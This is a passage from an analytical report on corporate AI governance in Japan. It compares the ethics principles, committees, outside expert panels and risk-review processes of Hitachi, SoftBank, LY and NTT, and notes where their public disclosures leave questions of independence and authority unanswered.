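Hitachi's principles set three standards of conduct, one for each stage of an AI system's life. The company should plan AI for a sustainable society, deploy it from a human-centric perspective, and maintain it so that it provides long-term value. Seven items also apply at every stage: safety, security, privacy, compliance, fairness (including preventing discrimination), transparency (including being able to explain and answer for what an AI system does), and responsible development and use.

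The standard on maintenance suits a company whose products may stay in service for decades. A system that controls power plant equipment can become unsafe when conditions change, even if it passed every check at launch.

Hitachi wrote the principles before it had a company-wide system for applying them. In September 2021, MIC's council reported that Hitachi was still studying its future governance structure. At that point, only projects handled by its data science lab went through an ethics self-check, which the lab used to gain experience. Hitachi (2024) reports that it issued guidelines for employees' use of generative AI in August 2023 and extended them to services for customers in March 2024.

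### Hitachi's AI Supervisory Committee

Hitachi had a more elaborate structure by November 2025, when it answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. According to its report to the OECD, a governance office under the Chief Legal Officer writes the rules, and teams in each department assess individual projects. An AI Supervisory Committee receives reports of AI vulnerabilities and incidents.

Hitachi describes the committee but does not say when it was founded or name its chair or members. It probably set the committee up after September 2021, because it told MIC that month that its plans were unfinished.

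When asked whether it uses independent expertise to assess risk, Hitachi gave "inviting external advisors to the AI Supervisory Committee" as an example. It did not say who the advisors are, how often it invites them or whether they can vote. The wording suggests that they attend as guests and offer opinions, so it is weak evidence of outside control.

Hitachi also has an AI Advisory Board of outside experts and shares the results of risk and impact assessments with them, so the board may learn about actual systems as well as general policy. Hitachi does not say whether the advisers invited to the committee come from this board.

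A customer project goes through roughly these steps:

1. At the planning stage, the people responsible for the project assess its risks with a checklist and guidelines, with help from their department's governance team.
2. They class it as high risk if it could affect human life or fundamental rights, or influence people's emotions and thoughts.
3. A specialised committee carries out an "AI Ethics Risk Assessment" of high-risk projects.
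4. Before release, a team independent of the developers verifies quality, and the customer runs acceptance tests.
5. After release, staff monitor the system.

The definition of high risk is broad and could cover a chatbot that influences its users' thoughts as well as a system that controls a train. Hitachi describes how employees assess and reduce risks, but it does not say whether the specialised committee is the AI Supervisory Committee, who decides when the committee and the business disagree, or who can refuse a project.

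### Checks in Hitachi's research group

Hitachi's Research & Development Group has had its own AI Ethics Committee since 2021, with members from the different research centres. Toshiki Sugawara, who has run the secretariat since the start, and the researcher Masayoshi Mase explain the process in a Hitachi interview, *Accelerating social implementation of safe and secure AI*.

Researchers fill in a checklist before they begin a project that involves AI. Committee members review it and give feedback, especially if substantial risk remains after the planned precautions. The researchers complete the checklist again before they announce results, run a trial with a customer or demonstrate the technology outside the company. The committee receives more than 500 checklists a year.

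Sugawara says the purpose is to share information about risk, to keep researchers from going ahead after unreasonably deciding alone that the risk is low. Members from other fields may also notice problems that a specialist missed. As at Fujitsu, someone who wants the project to go ahead starts the process by filling in a form. If the risk remains high, the research department considers countermeasures and informs others. Sugawara and Mase do not mention a power to end the research.

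The group also borrows a training method from factory safety, in which workers look at a situation and discuss what could go wrong. In one exercise, researchers consider a service that uses generative AI to answer questions about data from an industrial plant. They might conclude that the service should answer only certain kinds of questions, or that a person must check its advice because wrong data could be dangerous.

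Mase argues that early checks save time because the business and intellectual property departments would otherwise raise the same problems just before launch. This is plausible, and it gives researchers a practical reason to cooperate. Hitachi also says on its research site that it does not want AI ethics to constrain innovation, a position that would make a committee less inclined to stop promising work.

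Customers may be a stronger check. Mase says that infrastructure projects do not adopt AI if Hitachi cannot explain in detail why the AI reached a decision, and that the company has faced this problem repeatedly.

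## SoftBank, LY Corporation and NTT: telecom and internet groups

SoftBank Corp. ("SoftBank") is a telecom company, while SoftBank Group Corp. ("SoftBank Group") is the investment company at the top of the group. LY Corporation is also part of the group, and one of SoftBank's outside directors calls SoftBank LY's parent company in SoftBank's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). LY took its present form on 1 October 2023, when the holding company Z Holdings merged with LINE, Yahoo Japan and two other companies and changed its name to LY Corporation. SoftBank, SoftBank Group and LY each have their own arrangements for AI. NTT is a separate group.

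### SoftBank's AI Ethics Policy

SoftBank's AI Ethics Policy took effect on 12 July 2022, and the company revised it on 31 July 2026. It has seven headings:

- human-centered principles
- fairness
- transparency and accountability
- safety
- privacy and security
- education in AI skills and literacy
- innovation

SoftBank's board of directors has endorsed the policy. SoftBank lists about 80 affiliates that apply it, including the payment company PayPay and SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models. LY is not on the list.

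The first heading includes a surprisingly strict rule that AI should be used "only as a decision-making aid" for people solving social problems. This is hard to reconcile with the AI agents that SoftBank wants to bring to Japanese companies. In its account of a March 2025 briefing, SoftBank (2025) gave the example of an agent that places an order for a user instead of just answering questions about the product. SoftBank could reply that a person still chooses the agent's task and that the policy calls for no more than "appropriate" human involvement, but on that reading the word "only" restricts little.

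### SoftBank's AI Ethics Committee

In February 2024 SoftBank told investors about an "AI Governance Committee" that would act as a check on the company. SoftBank hoped to recruit outside experts from overseas and other industries, according to its *Q&A at ESG Briefing Session* (2024). The planned committee apparently became the AI Ethics Committee, which SoftBank founded in April 2024 and which has both employees and outside experts as members.

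SoftBank's *AI Ethics and Governance* lists Kyoko Hoashi, a senior director in the company's Digital Governance Division, as the committee's chair. It does not name the outside experts or give their number. SoftBank told the OECD that the committee meets regularly, but it has not published a list of meetings. SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI* adds only that the committee has discussed regulatory trends and other issues in Japan and abroad. The public therefore cannot check whether SoftBank found its overseas experts, or whether employees outnumber the outsiders. Fujitsu's panel, by comparison, consists entirely of outsiders whose names are public.

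SoftBank's descriptions of the committee's power differ. Hironobu Tamba, a vice president, told the March 2025 briefing that its task included "determining how AI should be responsibly used". The company's governance page describes an advisory board that proposes policies, spreads information, examines internal cases and gives advice. The governance page is the better guide because it also names the decision-maker, Chief AI Governance Officer Tadashi Iida, who is also SoftBank's chief risk officer and chief information security officer.

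Hoashi has more influence than the chair of a purely advisory group. If someone raises a concern about an inappropriate use of AI, Hoashi assesses it with the heads of the departments involved and works out a response. For a serious incident, SoftBank would set up an emergency headquarters under its president. The company told the OECD in April 2025 that it had not yet had an AI incident.

A chair from the governance staff can put good advice into practice quickly. But Hoashi's division belongs to the IT unit that runs SoftBank's AI governance, so the outside experts are commenting on the work of their chair's colleagues.

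### How SoftBank reviews AI services

In December 2024, SoftBank began sorting AI projects into four risk levels (prohibited, high, middle and low). According to SoftBank's Hiroshima report (2025), employees judge each project on two scales. The first combines the categories of the EU's AI Act with a list of high-risk sectors in Japan, such as finance, energy, telecommunications and healthcare. The second uses SoftBank's own criteria, including number of users and revenue. SoftBank tells employees to use forecasts for these rather than current figures, presumably so that a small trial of a future mass-market service doesn't count as minor.

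At SoftBank, the department that uses the AI is responsible for the risk decision. Its staff go through a checklist at the planning stage, and a central unit re-evaluates certain risks. Before release, the service undergoes a vulnerability assessment, and the departments for data, law, intellectual property and AI governance review it at a meeting. Executives join the meeting for high-risk cases, and SoftBank reviews those services again every few months after release.

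SoftBank also says it does not release services that fail its quality standards. This is a clearer power to block a release than Sony or Panasonic describes, but it concerns quality assurance, and SoftBank does not say how often it has done so.

SoftBank told the OECD that its AI Ethics Committee, which is not a step in this process, helps to keep its internal rules and its handling of "sampled cases" objective. The outside experts therefore see some real projects, unlike Fujitsu's panel, which does not review individual projects. But SoftBank does not say who picks the sample, how large it is or whether the committee sees a case before release. If the governance staff pick the sample, they could leave out the cases most likely to embarrass them.

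An outside organisation has certified that the management system behind SoftBank's TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares data for generative AI, meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This is stronger evidence than a company's own description, but it covers only one service. SoftBank says it will consider certification for others.

### SoftBank Group's working group

SoftBank Group formed an AI Governance Working Group in April 2024, the same month SoftBank founded its committee. The working group sits under the Group Risk and Compliance Committee and discusses how to govern AI across the companies SoftBank Group owns. The legal department has coordinated the work since fiscal 2025. SoftBank Group does not name the members or mention any outsiders among them.

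SoftBank Group, the investment company, supervises its group companies lightly. It assesses them once a year and otherwise prefers dialogue and support that respect their autonomy. It is stricter about its own use of AI, and its Information Security Committee evaluates each project before the company develops or adopts a system. Leaving product reviews to the subsidiaries makes sense for an investor, but a weak review might go unnoticed until the next annual assessment.

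### LY's expert panel on AI ethics

LY's outside panel is older than LY itself. Z Holdings founded the Expert Panel on AI Ethics in June 2021, and LY kept it after the merger. LY Corporation's *Dialogues with Experts* names three members, all academics:

- Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, who chairs the panel
- Hideaki Takeda, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics
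- Hiroki Habuka, a project professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law

The panel's first job was to help with the company's AI principles, which it discussed five times before Z Holdings (2022) announced its Basic Policy on AI Ethics on 6 July 2022. Fujitsu's committee, by contrast, first met six months after Fujitsu published its principles. Z Holdings did not say what the experts changed, so it is unclear how much their earlier involvement affected the policy.

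The policy has eight items: diversity of information, a peaceful and sustainable society, governance controls, fairness, transparency and accountability, safety and security, privacy, and training people in AI. Putting diversity of information first suits a company that decides which news and search results millions of people see. Under governance controls, the company promises to disclose the facts promptly if an incident harms users or society.

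Ohya welcomed the policy but said the question now was how to build governance that reflected it. LY Corporation's *Basic Policy on AI Ethics* has the same eight items, almost word for word, with LY's name in place of Z Holdings'. The items predate the release of ChatGPT, and LY deals with generative AI in more detailed guidelines.

LY lists 11 meetings of the panel, from 22 June 2021 to 4 September 2025. The first five, which ended in May 2022, match the five discussions of the policy. LY gives no topics for the other six, only a general remit: how the company should use AI, whether the policy meets the needs of users and society, and whether LY's own rules are effective and consistent with the policy.

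The panel probably still exists, because LY's current description of its AI governance includes it, but it is less certain that the panel still meets. It met about every six months from 2023 to 2025, and at that pace it should have met at least twice since September 2025. LY may have been slow to update the web page that lists the meetings, which is dated January 2025 although it includes later ones.

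### LY's other panels

LY has also used outside panels for questions close to AI ethics.

| Panel | Subject | Chair | Meetings listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Use of AI and LY's rules for it | Takehiro Ohya | June 2021 to September 2025 |
| Privacy | Handling of users' data | None named | August 2019 to December 2024, including earlier versions |
| Information disclosure | Requests for information from investigators | Masahide Maeda | March 2021 to September 2025 |
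| Democracy (ended) | Disinformation and the role of online platforms | Tatsuhiko Yamamoto | January 2021 to January 2024 |

The privacy panel is less independent than the AI ethics panel because its seven members include one of LY's outside directors and an adviser to the company. But LY says more about the privacy panel's work. In 2024 its members discussed an intruder's access to LY's systems, the government guidance that followed, and an error in the LINE app's photo albums. The list of AI ethics meetings doesn't show whether Ohya's panel has ever examined a specific failure.

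The democracy panel went further and published its own conclusions. Its interim report of June 2022 made recommendations on fake news, and its final report of March 2024 assessed LY's progress on them. The members also thought that some regulation of online platforms needed discussion, which a platform company might not have said on its own. They said that platforms needed rules for articles written by AI, but did not examine generative AI in detail. LY could ask its AI ethics panel to publish a similar assessment.

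### Who decides on AI projects at LY

At LY Corporation, employees make the decisions on projects. LY created an AI ethics governance division in October 2023. In May 2025 it adopted regulations under which the president appoints a person responsible for AI governance. LY's *Responsible AI Initiatives* describes the post but doesn't name the person who holds it.

LY uses three risk levels. The governance division leads the decision on high-risk projects, together with top executives, such as the chief information security officer, and committees from several departments. For medium-risk projects, specialists advise the business team on reducing the risk. For low-risk projects, employees decide for themselves under conditions LY has set in advance. The company says these assessments lead to a decision on whether to proceed, so it can apparently stop a project, though it does not report having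 done so.

The outside panel advises on "major decisions related to AI governance", which probably means rules and structure more than individual products. LY's organisation chart connects the panel to the governance division rather than to the board of directors.

The low level matters because LY wants its employees to use AI constantly. It made generative AI mandatory at work in July 2025 and aims to double productivity within three years. Employees take risk training about every six months, and 96% had completed it as of May 2026. But a trained employee can still misjudge a case, and the division may then never hear of it. "Excessive dependence" is one of LY's ten main AI risks. LY may mean dependence among users of its services, but a company that requires AI at work has reason to watch for it among employees too.

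### A university course on AI ethics

SoftBank and LY also support AIR/E, a University of Tokyo programme that runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The University of Tokyo, SoftBank and LY (2026) say it should train people to build AI ethics into research and business design. Students and SoftBank employees attend lectures on subjects such as justice, creativity and security. Students also visit local governments that work with SoftBank, propose uses of AI for local problems and look for the ethical difficulties those uses would cause.

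The programme's research could be more critical than a company course because it focuses on "critical AI studies", a field whose scholars question the ideas about people and society on which AI ethics usually rests. The staff include Toko Tanaka, who studies media and gender. Kimiro Meguro, the head of the graduate school that hosts the programme, hopes it will help to overcome the problem of "making a Buddha without putting in the soul", a Japanese proverb about leaving out the essential part. The programme has no role in reviewing SoftBank's or LY's products.

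### NTT's AI Charter and the 2024 reform

NTT turned to outside experts well before it had a governance office. In June 2020 the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2020) announced that its lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka had joined an expert council on drafting an AI charter for the NTT group. NTT announced its AI Charter on 7 June 2024 without mentioning the council, so it is unclear how much of the experts' work is in the charter.

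NTT's charter addresses fears that AI could discriminate unintentionally, or restrict and steer people's behaviour without justification. NTT's *AI With Trust and Integrity* (2024) explains the company's approach under six themes: sustainable development, human autonomy, fairness and openness, security, privacy, and communication and co-creation with society. The human autonomy theme is particularly relevant to the fear that AI could steer people's behaviour.

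NTT introduced the charter as part of a larger reform (NTT, 2024). The company created the post of Co-CAIO to lead on the proper use of AI and its risks, with support from a new AI Governance Office. The office writes the group's rules and monitors how subsidiaries manage risk. NTT also issued guidelines on generative AI and a governance policy that sets a group-wide definition of AI risks.

Neither NTT's 2024 announcement nor its current governance page names the Co-CAIO or the head of the office. The number of Co-CAIOs is also uncertain. NTT's pages describe one, but Muneki Nemoto of NTT wrote of "Co-CAIOs" in the guide to the Hiroshima framework by Ema and colleagues.

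### How NTT's companies assess risk

NTT had about 330,000 employees and operated in more than 80 countries when it announced the reform, so a single committee could hardly review every project. Each group company appoints an AI risk management officer. The manager of an AI project assesses its risk with a common checklist, and the officer then assesses it again. They classify the project's risk as prohibited, high or limited.

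The second assessment is a safeguard because it means a second person looks at each NTT project. Under Fujitsu's 2023 process, a project manager's own answers could keep a project from reaching reviewers. However, the NTT officer still works for the company that hopes to profit from the project.

"Prohibited" is also milder than it sounds, because NTT says that the team must thoroughly rethink how such a project uses AI but does not say that it must abandon the project. For the other classes, the officer works to reduce the risk while the project moves forward. NTT's *AI Governance* describes the approach as "accelerator and guardrails" instead of a brake pedal. This approach may suit most projects, but NTT does not explain what happens when no redesign makes the risk acceptable.

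Under a separate set of monitoring rules, the holding company collects information on each group company's AI risks and helps with assessments when necessary. NTT does not publish the results, such as the number of projects in each class, so outsiders cannot tell whether some subsidiaries are stricter than others.

### Outside advice and cooperation at NTT

NTT's holding company, not a subsidiary such as NTT DATA, submitted answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire in April 2025 and an update that September. The OECD published the answers as report 98 under the name NTT, Inc., but the original copy bears the company's former name, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone Corporation.

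Asked in the questionnaire about independent outside expertise, NTT says in its Hiroshima report (2025) that it revises its risk definitions using insights from international discussions, industry groups and academic exchanges. It also seeks outside testers to examine language models used by the general public for weaknesses. NTT does not name a standing outside panel, which, unlike the testers, could question whether the company should offer a system at all.

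NTT's 2024 announcement, its governance page and its Hiroshima report mention neither the 2020 council nor a standing outside panel at the holding company or NTT DATA. But they describe the group's common system rather than every subsidiary's arrangements, so NTT DATA could still have its own panel.

Nemoto says NTT treats AI risk management as an area for collaboration rather than competition, and that it joined the OECD-led task force that designed the Hiroshima framework. NTT has to follow rules in many countries, and it says it improves its risk management by studying rules and cases from inside and outside the group.

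Nemoto also says that NTT's work on the Hiroshima process brought it media coverage, a reputation as a leader in AI risk management and more cohesion among the group's companies around the world. NTT therefore competes on its reputation for managing risk while cooperating on the methods.

This cooperation would be hardest when it involved sharing information about failures. NTT told the OECD that it shares information on vulnerabilities and incidents with government, industry, universities and other AI providers "as appropriate". When asked specifically about reporting incidents to outsiders and the public, it described a plan to share cases at meetings within the NTT group.
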